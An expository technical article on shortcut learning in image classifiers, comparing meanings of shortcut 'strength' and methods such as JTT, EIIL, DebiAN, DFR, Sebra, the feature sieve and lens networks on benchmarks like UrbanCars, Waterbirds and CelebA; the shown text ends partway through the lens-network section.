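# Removing shortcuts in stages during training, and what happens when the strongest one stays

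## What makes a shortcut weak or strong

Engineers train an image classifier by showing a neural network many labelled pictures and adjusting the network until its outputs match the labels. Any property of the pictures that predicts the labels can produce a match, so the network can end up using something other than what the label means. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. In one of its examples, a classifier labels cows correctly on grass but fails when the cow stands on a beach. In another, a pneumonia detector did well on scans from familiar hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia fairly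 well by combining this with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

Data sets usually contain several shortcuts. In a toy data set from the same paper, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of the image, while moons always appear at the top left or bottom right and are smaller. Shape, location and the number of white pixels each separate the two classes, and nothing in the training images favors one over the others. A standard network relied on location. Because there are often several shortcuts, many training schemes work in rounds, each time finding a cue the model depends on, suppressing it and training again. Some researchers worry that these schemes remove the weak shortcuts and leave the strongest. Whether they are right depends on what "strong" means, and researchers use the word in at least four ways.

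The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation between an input feature and the label as spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Relevant features are more often called core features. A core feature is the property that makes the label correct, such as the shape of the bird in a bird classifier. Which features are core depends on the task. If someone sorted the same bird photographs by habitat, the background would be core and the plumage would be a spurious cue. A cue can be spurious even if it agrees with the label in every training image.

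The survey uses "shortcut" only for a spurious correlation that a model actually uses. Much of the literature applies the word more loosely to any cue that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably in deployment, whether or not the model uses it. The looser sense is more useful for discussing which cues a model keeps and which it drops.

Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation or ERM, contains no correction for any of this. It looks for the model $f$ with the lowest average error over the $n$ training examples:

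$$\text{average error of } f = \frac{L(y_1, f(x_1)) + \dots + L(y_n, f(x_n))}{n}$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the inputs, $y_1$ to $y_n$ their labels, and $L$ a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) states that a model that minimises this pooled loss exploits every correlation in the training data. A cue that lowers the average loss is useful to the model whether it is core or spurious.

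### UrbanCars

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduces UrbanCars, a data set with two deliberate shortcuts that makes these ideas measurable. Each image has a cut-out car pasted onto the centre of a background scene and a co-occurring object pasted to the right of the car. The task is to classify the car as urban (sedans, hatchbacks) or country (pickups, vans), and the core feature is the car's body. One shortcut is the background, which shows either an urban scene, such as an alley or crosswalk, or a country scene, such as a forest or field road. The other is the co-occurring object, which is either urban (fireplugs, stop signs and parking meters) or country (cows, horses and sheep).

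The training set holds 8,000 images, 4,000 of each car type. The background matches the car type in 95% of images, and the object matches it in 95%. Li and colleagues made the two matches independent within each car type, so the probabilities multiply. Both cues match in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of images. Only the background fails to match in 0.05 × 0.95 = 4.75%, only the object fails to match in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%.

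| Background | Object | Share of training images | Expected number out of 8,000 | Example with a sedan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matches | matches | 90.25% | 7,220 | alley, fireplug |
| conflicts | matches | 4.75% | 380 | forest road, fireplug |
| matches | conflicts | 4.75% | 380 | alley, cow |
| conflicts | conflicts | 0.25% | 20 | forest road, cow |

An example is aligned with a shortcut when the shortcut agrees with the example's label, and conflicting when it disagrees. The terms come from the "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting" samples of *Learning from Failure* (2020), which trains one network with the help of a deliberately biased one. When there are two shortcuts, we have to specify which one we mean, since the sedan in the alley beside a cow is aligned with the background shortcut but conflicts with the object shortcut.

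Both cues point to the wrong car type in only about 20 training images, ten per type. A network could misclassify all of them and lose only a quarter of a percentage point of training accuracy.

Splitting the images by car type, background and object gives eight groups, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy over the eight. It is the customary yardstick for data sets with a single shortcut. Li and colleagues argue that it serves badly for two, because it attends only to the groups in which both cues are uncommon. They add three measures. Each starts from the in-distribution accuracy, which is the average over groups weighted by the training frequencies in the table, and records how far accuracy moves from there:

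- the background gap, on images where only the background conflicts with the label;
- the object gap, on images where only the object conflicts;
- the combined gap, on images where both conflict.

A drop shows up as a negative number. In the validation and test sets, each cue matches the car type half the time, so the rare groups have enough images to measure.

A hypothetical classifier that uses only the background has an in-distribution accuracy of 95%. Its background gap is −95 points because it gets every image with a misleading background wrong, and its combined gap is also −95. Its object gap is +5 because the background still gives the right answer on every image where only the object is misleading. A classifier that uses only the object has the background and object gaps reversed, but both classifiers have a worst-group accuracy of zero. Identifying which shortcut survived a removal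 procedure therefore requires the separate gaps. They also reveal what Li and colleagues named the Whac-A-Mole problem, in which suppressing one shortcut increases the model's reliance on another.

### Four meanings of "strong"

The worry about strong shortcuts comes from *MiMu* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a training method for Transformers, the network design behind most current language models. *MiMu* defines a shortcut's strength by how much a model relies on it. According to the paper, stronger shortcuts also generalise worse. This definition makes strength a property of a trained model, so nobody can determine it from the data before training. It also makes "the model relies most on the strongest shortcut" true by definition.

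Changing only the cue gives a fairly direct measure of how much a model relies on it. Grunenwald and colleagues use film reviews that contain an actor's name, with Morgan Freeman mostly in positive reviews and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. They test the model on three versions of each test review: the original, one with the actor who fits its sentiment, and one with the actor who does not. They measure reliance as the drop in accuracy from the original to the misleading version.

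Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, go further and build reliance into the definition of a shortcut, after observing that the field has no single formal one. Some researchers define shortcuts by failure under changed conditions, others by the lack of a causal link to the label or by fragility under adversarial changes to the input. Their definition uses two sets of input pairs. For cars, one set pairs images of the same car type on different backgrounds, which a correct model labels the same, and the other pairs images of different car types on the same background, which a correct model labels differently. The score, called shortcut bias, compares the model's errors on the two sets. It is 0 for a model that follows only the car and 1, the maximum, for a model that follows only the background and therefore fails on every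 pair.

A second meaning of strength is **predictivity**, how often the cue agrees with the label in the training data. Li and colleagues use this meaning when they set the "strength" of both UrbanCars shortcuts, the background and the object, to 0.95. By this measure, which depends only on the data, the two shortcuts are equally strong.

The background and the object take up very different amounts of the image. The square framing the car has sides half as long as the image's, and the square framing the object has sides a quarter as long. The object therefore fits within about 6% of the picture, while the background fills at least two thirds of it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call this kind of difference one of **availability**, which is how easily a network can extract a cue from the input, regardless of how well the cue predicts the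 label. They manipulate availability by amplification, which multiplies the cue's signal (in an image, this can mean giving it more pixels), and by nesting, which buries the cue under layers of nonlinear transformation that the network has to undo. They separate availability from predictivity because networks sometimes rely on a less predictive cue over a more predictive one, which predictivity cannot explain. They also point out that an earlier formal notion of "strength", due to Pezeshki and colleagues, does not separate the two.

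The two quantities are easier to separate in a designed experiment than in found data. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, measure a cue's availability by how closely it lines up with the patterns a network fits fastest. These patterns are the leading eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which describes how a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. Their linear model fits a pattern faster when a larger share of the training data clusters around it. Availability then depends partly on how common the cue is, so changing the mix of examples can change both quantities at once.

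A fourth meaning of strength is **presence**, or how common the cue is. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) describe a spurious signal as relatively weak when only a minority of a class carries it, though they also vary strength by enlarging the region the cue covers. The film reviews separate presence from predictivity by design. An actor's name appears in 5% of reviews, and when it appears, it agrees with the sentiment 100% of the time in one part of the training data and 85% in the other. UrbanCars cannot separate presence from predictivity because every image has a background and an object.

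A case adapted from Mulchandani and Kim shows how much the meanings of "weak" and "strong" can differ. They train a classifier to tell men from women in photographs of celebrities, where 10% of the men and none of the women wear eyeglasses. The adaptation assumes equal numbers of men and women and adds an invented second shortcut, a studio backdrop in one of two colours, with the colour matching the label in 95% of all images.

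| | Eyeglasses | Backdrop |
|---|---|---|
| Images that carry the cue | 5% | 100% |
| Agreement with the label where the cue is present | 100% | 95% |
| Accuracy of a rule that uses only this cue | 55% | 95% |

Eyeglasses are the better evidence when they appear, because they determine the label. Their absence is almost uninformative, since about 47% of the people without glasses are men. The backdrop is present more often and predicts the label more accurately overall. It is probably also more available, since it covers more of the picture. Determining which cue is stronger in Zhao and colleagues' sense would require training a network and changing each cue in turn.

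Two further usages complicate matters. *Sebra* (2025), a method that ranks the training examples of each class by the strength of their spurious signal, treats strength as something that varies from one image to the next: the same kind of background can be a loud cue in one photograph and a faint one in another. And Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, uses "salience" for the weight a shortcut carries in the decision of a simple linear model. When the model learns from unlimited noisy data, the salience of a shortcut that agrees with the label with probability $\rho$ is the log-odds

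$$s = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho},$$

which is about 2.9 for an agreement of 95% and 2.2 for 90%. When the data contain no noise and the model separates the classes with the widest possible margin, salience is instead the square of the feature's numerical size. One word thus tracks predictivity in the noisy case and something close to amplification in the noiseless one.

### The worry, and the opposite expectation

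Zhao and colleagues write that, in the course of removing shortcuts, "it is possible to eliminate weak shortcuts while retaining strong ones". They also write that eliminating a shortcut without prior knowledge of which are weak and which are strong may push the model to rely more heavily on the strong ones. In the first case, the procedure fails to remove the strong shortcut, which could stay exactly as influential as before. In the second, the strong shortcut could become more influential because the weak one is gone, which would be a Whac-A-Mole effect and arguably worse.

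The argument starts from a comparison of models trained with backgrounds, with watermarks and with both. Models with both cues tended to perform somewhere between the models with only one. If a weak shortcut dilutes a strong one, removing the weak one should return the model to the worse of the two single-cue conditions. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why a removal procedure should affect the weak shortcut first.

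Other authors expect the reverse order. Alavi describes a procedure that randomly edits each suspected shortcut, measures how much the model's output changes, and deals with the cue that changes it most. In the linear model, this takes shortcuts in decreasing order of salience. Mulchandani and Kim reach a similar expectation by a different argument. Many schemes identify the examples with a shortcut by how easily a network learns them, which gives little information unless the spurious signal is much stronger than the core one. On that view, these schemes miss the weak shortcuts.

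Both expectations can be right, for different tools and different kinds of strength. Zhao and colleagues' method hides random positions in the input from the model's attention, and they acknowledge that a strong shortcut may remain in the positions left uncovered. In a picture from UrbanCars, a random mask will sometimes hide the whole fireplug but almost never the whole alley, so masking most affects the cue that takes up less of the image. A procedure that ranks cues by their effect on the output would start with the alley if the network relied on it more than on the fireplug.

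## Staged removal by dropping or reweighting training examples

Changing how much each training image counts can weaken a shortcut. If images that conflict with the shortcut count for more, the shortcut predicts the label less well and the model gains less from using it. These images are hard to find because usually nobody has labelled which ones conflict. Most schemes guess by using a second network, called a reference model, which is deliberately biased or only briefly trained. They assume that the images this model gets right contain the shortcut and that the images it gets wrong conflict with the shortcut.

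### Learning from Failure, JTT and EIIL

*Learning from Failure* starts from an experiment with coloured digits. In 99% of the training images, the digit had the colour typical of its class. A network trained to name the digit scored only 50% on images where colour and digit were unrelated, while a network trained on unbiased images scored 96%. When the task was to name the colour and the digit was the shortcut, accuracy stayed at almost 100%. A shortcut did damage only when it was easier to learn than the labelled property. When the shortcut was harmful, the loss on images that fit it fell quickly towards zero early in training, while the loss on images that conflicted with it first rose.

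The method trains two networks side by side. The biased one minimises

$$\frac{1-p^q}{q},$$

where $p$ is the probability it gives the correct label and $q$ is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary gradient multiplied by $p^q$, so images that the network already classifies confidently have more influence on the next update, and its early preference hardens. The other network, which is the one to be used, trains on the same images with the weight

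$$W = \frac{L_B}{L_B + L_D},$$

where $L_B$ and $L_D$ are the losses of the biased and the corrected network. Suppose the biased network gives the right label a probability of 0.99 for a sedan in an alley, and the corrected network gives it 0.6. The losses are 0.01 and 0.51, and the weight is 0.02. For a sedan on a forest road, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.5, the weight is 0.81.

This method should remove the easiest shortcut first. Training runs for a preset number of steps, with no check on whether another shortcut remains. If an easy cue predicts most labels, the biased network may never learn a harder one, in which case images that conflict with the harder cue get no extra weight.

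Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) simplified the procedure in *Just Train Twice* (JTT). Their method trains a reference model normally for $T$ epochs (passes through the data) and collects the images it misclassifies. It then trains a new model on a data set that repeats each of those images $\lambda$ times. They tested it on Waterbirds, a data set of land and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images (1.2%) show a waterbird on land. The reference model misclassified 87.5% of these, and they made up 19% of all the misclassified images. JTT raised accuracy on the worst group from 72.6% to 86.7%. Replacing every misclassified image with a random one from the same group lowered this accuracy by less than a point, so the mix of groups matters much more than the particular images.

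JTT depends heavily on $T$. On Waterbirds it worked well when the reference trained for 40 to 60 epochs and worse when it trained for much less or much more. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, point out that, at the extreme, a reference that fits the training data perfectly makes no errors, so it identifies no conflicting images. Liu and colleagues chose $T$ and $\lambda$ with a small validation set that had group labels, which in practice means tuning JTT to target a shortcut that somebody already knew about. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 62.5%.

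Liu and colleagues tried running JTT in many rounds on Waterbirds, with each round using the errors of the latest model. They concluded that the set of errors should stay fixed, but their results count more against frequent updates than against updating in general. Updating the set every 10 epochs reduced worst-group accuracy to 77.1%, and every 20 epochs reduced it to 72.1%. Updating every 30 epochs gave 86.8% and every 50 gave 88.6%, slightly better than no updates.

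Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use the reference model differently. Their method, EIIL, freezes the reference and divides the training images into two "environments", $e_1$ and $e_2$, chosen to violate the following condition as badly as possible:

$$E[y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\, e_1] = E[y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\, e_2]$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the network's internal description of an image and $y$ is its label. The condition holds when images with the same description have the same average label in both environments. If the reference model uses only a shortcut, the split that most violates the condition puts all aligned images in one environment and all conflicting images in the other. EIIL then trains a new model with an existing method that uses the two environments, such as one that penalises violations of the condition.

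In tests with coloured digits, Creager and colleagues found that EIIL failed when the reference model learned the core feature instead of the shortcut. They first flipped 25% of the labels, so the digit's shape agreed with the label 75% of the time, while colour agreed 85% of the time in training and 10% in testing. Standard training reached 13.8% accuracy on the test and EIIL reached 68.4%, where the best possible was 75%. With fewer than 10% of labels flipped, shape predicted the label better than colour, so the reference learned shape and EIIL failed because it in effect treated shape as the shortcut. A hand-built reference that used only colour worked at every noise level. On Waterbirds, EIIL did better with partly trained references, probably because networks learn background colour early. The researchers also tried alternating between updating the environments and the model but found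 no benefit.

### Why one reference model finds one shortcut

When there are two shortcuts, the reference model's stopping time determines which one the scheme removes. Li and colleagues, who built UrbanCars, trained a network normally and measured how often its predictions matched each cue on balanced validation images, where they would match an ignored cue about half the time. After one epoch, the predictions matched the background on 82.6% of images and the object on 60.6%. After two, both figures were about 71%. A reference model stopped after the first epoch therefore mostly identifies images with misleading backgrounds, and one stopped after the second is better at identifying images with misleading objects.

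In UrbanCars, upweighting the images that a reference model misclassifies can remove one shortcut while leaving the other as predictive as before. Suppose the reference model uses only the background. It misclassifies 400 of the 8,000 training images: 380 where only the background conflicts with the label and 20 where both the background and the object do. If each of the 400 counts 19 times, they balance the other 7,600, and the background agrees with the label exactly half the time, so it no longer predicts the label. The object matches the car in 380 of the 400 misclassified images and in 7,220 of the other 7,600. Both shares are 95%, so no choice of weight changes how often the object agrees with the label.

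Li and colleagues found this pattern in trained models. JTT and EIIL reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the object when the reference model was trained for one epoch, and did the reverse when it was trained for two. Neither method has a second round to correct for the remaining cue.

### DebiAN

Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, had proposed a remedy for this problem. They argued that a classifier learns different shortcuts at different stages, so a reference frozen early will miss the later ones. Their method, DebiAN, alternates between training the classifier and training a "discoverer", which divides the images of each class into two groups. The discoverer minimises

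$$-\log\left|\bar P_+ - \bar P_-\right|,$$

where $\bar P_+$ and $\bar P_-$ are the classifier's average probabilities for the correct label in the two groups. The loss is lowest when the classifier does much better on one group than on the other. Images in the group where it does worse then count up to twice as much in the classifier's next update. DebiAN should therefore start with the cue the classifier relies on most at that moment and move to another as this reliance weakens. Ideally it would have nothing left to correct once no division produced a gap.

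Putting every image in one group could also make this loss small, so Li, Hoogs and Xu added a penalty for groups of unequal size. They acknowledge that the penalty makes the right division harder to find, though it helped overall in their tests. To estimate how much harder using their formulas, suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.98 for urban cars in city scenes and 0.40 for the 5% in country scenes. Separating the two exactly gives a loss of 0.54 and a size penalty of 2.30. Adding city scenes to the smaller group until it holds half the class makes the gap between the groups' average probabilities ten times smaller, which raises the loss to 2.85 but removes the penalty. The total is about 2.85 either way, so isolating the conflicting images doesn't lower it.

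The limit on the weights may matter more. Even if DebiAN found all 400 images with misleading backgrounds and doubled their weight, the background would still agree with the label in 7,600 of 8,400 weighted images, or about 90%. This may be why DebiAN's gaps on UrbanCars were almost the same as standard training's.

### Retraining the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) presents deep feature reweighting, or DFR. The method keeps a network that has had standard training and replaces only its last layer, which combines the network's internal features into a decision. It uses no reference model and fits the new layer by logistic regression on a small set of images in which all groups are equally common.

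The method assumes that the network has learned the core feature but gives it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with versions of Waterbirds. A network trained on images in which the background always matched the bird scored 38.4% on the worst group. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. The first network could therefore recognise the birds, but its predictions often followed the background instead.

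Those networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, whose more than one million labeled photographs could have taught them about birds. The researchers therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a simple digit, the shortcut, in the top half and a harder picture below. They could usually recover the lower picture's class from the network's internal features, even when the network's own predictions did not depend on it. But when the lower picture was a photograph of a car or truck and the digit matched the label in every training image, the network had not learned the core feature well enough for a new last layer to use. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks can also lose important features on the way to the last layer. Retraining on features selected from every layer improved worst-group accuracy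 on several benchmarks.

DFR acts simultaneously on every cue that the retraining set balances, rather than removing shortcuts in order of strength, and it stops when the regression has converged. The new layer can still use any cue that predicts the label in that set. Balancing UrbanCars for both background and object means equalising eight groups, which requires labels for both cues. Someone who knew only about the background would equalise four groups, and the object would still match the car 95% of the time.

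### Sebra

*Sebra* is a fully staged method because it removes examples from training round after round. Its central assumption is that the more spurious cues an example contains, the sooner a network learns it. It measures an example's "spuriosity" as the share of the data set's spurious attributes it has. On UrbanCars, the training loss fit this assumption, falling quickly for images with the shortcuts and much more slowly for images without them.

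The paper illustrates the idea with cows and camels. Most cows in the training set stand on grass in daylight, and most camels stand in the desert at night. A network first separates the two by background. After the examples that fit this rule are removed from the training set, it uses the lighting instead, classifying daytime images as cows and nighttime images as camels. It learns what the animals look like only after those examples are removed too. The order of removal therefore ranks the examples from most to least spurious.

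To produce this order, Sebra gives each example $i$ two variables. The selection variable $v_i$ is 1 while the example is in training and 0 once it has left, and the weight $u_i$ sets its influence on the network. With $L_i$ as the example's loss, $\theta$ as the network's parameters and $t$ as the round, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta,u}\ \max_{v}\ \sum_i v_i^{t-1}\left\{v_i^t u_i L_i - \lambda v_i^t - \beta u_i + \beta u_i \ln u_i\right\}.$$

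The constant $\lambda$ keeps the procedure from retaining every example, and the terms with $\beta$ stop all the weights from falling to zero. Solving for each variable in turn gives a simple routine, where $p_i$ is the network's current probability for the correct label:

1. Set $v_i$ to 0 if $p_i$ exceeds a threshold. The example never returns, because $v_i^t$ can only be 0 or its previous value.
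2. Give each remaining example the weight $u_i = p_i^{1/\beta}$.
3. Update the network with these weights.
4. Add the examples that have just left to the ranking, in descending order of $u_i$.

On UrbanCars the threshold was 0.75 and $\beta$ was 1.25, so an image with a probability of 0.7 gets a weight of 0.75, and one with a probability of 0.1 gets 0.16. Sebra gives more weight to images the network has almost learned, so that the network finishes learning the current shortcut sooner. JTT does the reverse and gives extra weight to images the reference model gets wrong. The stated threshold rule departs slightly from the objective. With these settings, an exact solution would also drop images with probabilities below about 0.035, because their weights shrink faster than their losses grow. The rule keeps these images, which is necessary because many of them are likely to be the conflicting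 ones.

An idealised run on UrbanCars first drops the 7,600 images with matching backgrounds. It then drops the 380 of the remaining 400 that have matching objects, which leaves 20 for learning the car body. After the first step, every urban car has a country background and every country car an urban one, so the background predicts the label perfectly in reverse. A network could learn this reversed rule instead of learning to use the object. The training curves show agreement with the background dropping much more sharply than in standard training. The paper describes this as forgetting, but a reversed rule would also produce a drop. Agreement with the object and the car body reached higher peaks than in standard training, so the network was learning more than a reversed rule.

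The ranking matched the intended order well. That order put images with both cues matching first, then those with only the background matching, then those with only the object matching, and last those with neither. *Sebra* measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, and reports a score of 0.85. Ranking images by when standard training learned them scored 0.12. Adding only the removal of learned examples raised this to 0.79, so most of the improvement came from removal and a small part from the weights.

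The ranking does not correct the model by itself. For that, Sebra trains a new network with a contrastive loss, which pulls the internal descriptions of some pairs of images together and pushes others apart. For an image with description $z$, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{\sum_m e^{z\cdot z_m^+/\tau}}{\sum_m e^{z\cdot z_m^+/\tau}+\sum_n e^{z\cdot z_n^-/\tau}},$$

where each $z_m^+$ comes from an image of the same class that left training later, each $z_n^-$ comes from one of the same class and rank, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss responds to similarity. A sedan in an alley beside a fireplug moves closer to a sedan on a forest road beside a cow, and away from another sedan in an alley beside a fireplug. The first pair shares the car body but neither shortcut. A standard classification loss, trained at the same time, keeps the two car types apart.

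#### What Sebra removed

The table compares Sebra with standard training and Group DRO on UrbanCars. Group DRO uses labels for both shortcuts to reduce the loss of the worst group.

| Training method | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Sebra | 92.5% | −6.5 | −7.8 | −17.3 |

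Sebra nearly matched Group DRO on images where both cues mislead. It used no shortcut labels in training, but it did use a small labelled validation set to choose its settings. The background gap, which was the larger one under standard training, shrank by more than half. The object gap shrank by less than a third, a change smaller than the standard deviation of 5.1 points across the standard training runs. These results are good evidence that Sebra reduced the background shortcut, but much weaker evidence that it reduced the object shortcut.

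Results on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, point more clearly in the same direction. The task was to tell whether a person was smiling, with gender and age as shortcuts. Sebra reduced the gender gap from 22.7 points to 2.2, but the age gap grew from 2.0 points to 6.9. This is a Whac-A-Mole effect in which reliance on the strong shortcut fell and reliance on the weak one rose, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues feared. The age result varied by about 3 points between runs, so its exact size is uncertain.

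The shortcuts tested on ImageNet occur naturally in the data. Many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark, for example, and networks learn to associate it with the class. Adding a watermark to every test image reduced a standard network's accuracy by 26.6 points and Sebra's by 14.8. On a test of background reliance, accuracy dropped by 5.5 points for the standard network and 3.2 for Sebra. On artistic renditions of objects, which test reliance on texture, the drops were nearly the same, at 56.0 points for the standard network and 54.8 for Sebra. Ordinary ImageNet accuracy was 76.1% for the standard network and 74.9% for Sebra.

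Sebra's ranking phase ends on schedule, and any images still in training go to the end of the list. The list doesn't mark where the network switched from shortcuts to the core feature. If a shortcut is harder to learn than the core feature, it may never get its own round. Mislabelled images are hard to learn, so they end up among the examples ranked least spurious. Class imbalance can make the ranking fail altogether. However, inspecting the ranking did reveal an unintended correlation in UrbanCars between the car's colour and the urban class.

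### Schemes from 2026

Newer methods try to get more information from the reference stage. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) gives each image two difficulty scores, because a single score mostly reflects the shortcut. For example, a common-looking bird on an unusual background can seem harder than a rare bird on a usual one. Fazla and Hashemi first train a biased network, giving more weight each epoch to the images with the lowest losses. They then freeze it and train a second network with the logarithm of the first one's predictions added to its outputs. The second network has little left to learn from images whose labels the first already predicts, so it mainly learns what the shortcut cannot explain. An image's two scores come from its accumulated loss in each network, and they determine which images to keep.

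A new model then gets standard training on only the selected images. On Waterbirds, using 10% of the training set improved worst-group accuracy by 11.33% over standard training. The selection distinguishes an easy bird from an easy background, which JTT's list of errors cannot do. But it still has only one score for everything the biased network learned, so it would not score a background and an object separately if the network learned them together.

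*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the dependence on a single network. Its method, CHORD, runs the same images through several networks that have learned different features. It uses each network's features to split every class in two, separating the images that are closer to the average of another class than to that of their own. CHORD then tests each split in the network being corrected by reducing the features on which the two groups differ and checking which of the separated images return to their own class. Those images get more weight when CHORD retrains the last layer.

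CHORD compares several finished networks, so it doesn't depend on stopping one network's training at the right epoch. A shortcut that is hard to detect in one network's features may be easier to detect in another's. On four standard benchmarks, CHORD had the highest worst-group accuracy of the compared methods that used no shortcut labels. But an image can get extra weight only if the network being corrected already places it closer to another class. A shortcut too weak to move images that far would produce no candidates, even if it were clearly detectable in the other networks. Like DFR, CHORD also needs the core feature to be present in the frozen network.

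## Staged removal by erasing, masking or editing features

Reweighting works only if some training images conflict with the shortcut. If the background matched the car in every image, no set of weights would make the background less predictive. Other methods erase the shortcut from the network's internal features, hide parts of the input or edit the images. They can work without conflicting examples, but they leave in place any shortcut they can't target, however strong it is. Erasing requires detecting the shortcut, and editing requires changing it without changing the core feature.

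### The feature sieve

Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, assume that a network computes simple features in its early layers and that these features then spread through the later ones, which leaves the network little reason to learn anything more complex. Their method, SIFER, attaches a small auxiliary network to an intermediate layer of the main network and alternates between two steps:

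1. Train the main network on the labels as usual, and train the auxiliary network to predict the same labels from the intermediate layer. The auxiliary network's errors do not change the main network, so it can use only features that are already there.
2. After every $F$ batches of images, freeze the auxiliary network and update the main network's layers below it, using a loss that makes the auxiliary network's predictions uninformative.

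The second step uses a "forgetting loss", which for $n$ classes is

$$L_f = -\frac{1}{n}\left(\log \hat p_1 + \dots + \log \hat p_n\right),$$

where $\hat p_k$ is the auxiliary network's probability for class $k$. The loss is lowest when every class gets the probability $1/n$. With two classes, it is 2.31 for a prediction of 99% and 1%, and 0.69 for an even split. The true label doesn't appear in it, so a confident prediction costs the same whether it is right or wrong. The early layers can lower the loss by no longer passing on the cue. They might also pass it on in a form that the frozen auxiliary network cannot read, in which case the next round of training gives that network a chance to find it again.

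The position and depth of the auxiliary network determine how complex a feature it can detect. Tiwari and Shenoy use the error on a validation set to choose these settings, the value of $F$ and the weight of the forgetting loss. Training without forgetting is one of the options, so the sieve should do no worse than standard training on the validation data. The validation set in effect determines which features are treated as shortcuts, which matters because, as they point out, a simple feature is sometimes the best and least biased one.

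They tested this control on two data sets in which a simple and a complex feature both predicted the label perfectly. In the first, every 0 was red and every 1 was green. In the second, each image combined a digit with a photograph, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks. They randomised the unwanted feature in the validation set and then measured test accuracy with one feature randomised at a time. These are the results when they wanted the network to use the complex feature:

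| Data set | Method | Accuracy when only the complex feature is informative | Accuracy when only the simple feature is informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits (complex: digit; simple: colour) | Standard training | 57.0% | 92.2% |
| | Feature sieve | 99.5% | 58.1% |
| Digits with vehicles (complex: vehicle; simple: digit) | Standard training | 58.1% | 100% |
| | Feature sieve | 62.4% | 48.9% |

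On the coloured digits, the sieve replaced one feature with the other. On the digits with vehicles, it removed the shortcut completely, but accuracy from the vehicle alone rose by only about 4 points, less than the 4.6-point variation between runs. So removing the strongest shortcut was not enough to make the network classify by the core feature. The sieve did make the vehicle easier to read from the network's upper layers, so the network may have represented it better than its predictions suggest.

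The results on natural photographs were better. In one benchmark, Biased Activity Recognition, the model has to identify the action a person is performing. Every training image shows an action against its typical background, such as rocks for climbing, so the background works as a shortcut. The test images show different backgrounds, such as ice. When the validation images came from the test distribution, the sieve scored 72.1% and standard training 51.9%. When they came from the training distribution, where the shortcut still works, the scores were 65.8% and 35.3%. Much of that second gap may come from the starting features, since standard training on top of self-supervised features scored 60.9%.

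On CelebA, the task was to predict hair colour, and more than 99% of the blond people in the training set were women. The sieve raised accuracy on conflicting images from 52.5% to 88.0%. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify, it raised accuracy from 24.9% to 40.0%.

These benchmarks do not show which of several shortcuts the sieve would remove first. Its design favours removing cues that the auxiliary network can detect at its layer. If the main network computes a cue only in later layers, the sieve will miss it even if the network relies on it heavily. Attaching the auxiliary network to a later layer would let the sieve remove more complex cues, but it would also expose more of the core features to erasure.

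### The lens network

Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, remove the shortcut from the image before the classifier receives it. They place an image-editing network, called a lens, in front of the classifier. One part of the lens produces a mask $A$, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and another produces a replacement image $R$. The classifier then receives

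$$I' = A \cdot R + (1-A)\cdot I,$$

where $I$ is the original image. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce its errors and the lens to increase them, so the lens learns to paint over whatever the classifier depends on. A penalty applies when the average of $A$ exceeds a set share $\rho$ of the image. The part that produces the mask also has a low capacity, meaning that it can recognise only simple patterns.

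At first, the classifier stopped using the shortcut once the lens removed it, the lens then stopped removing it, and the cycle repeated. Müller and colleagues reduced this cycling by also training the classifier on the unedited images, so that it kept using the shortcut and the lens kept removing it. As a result, the finished classifier may still follow the shortcut in an unedited image. Their accuracy tests used images without shortcuts, so they do not measure how often a misleading shortcut would cause the classifier to make a mistake.

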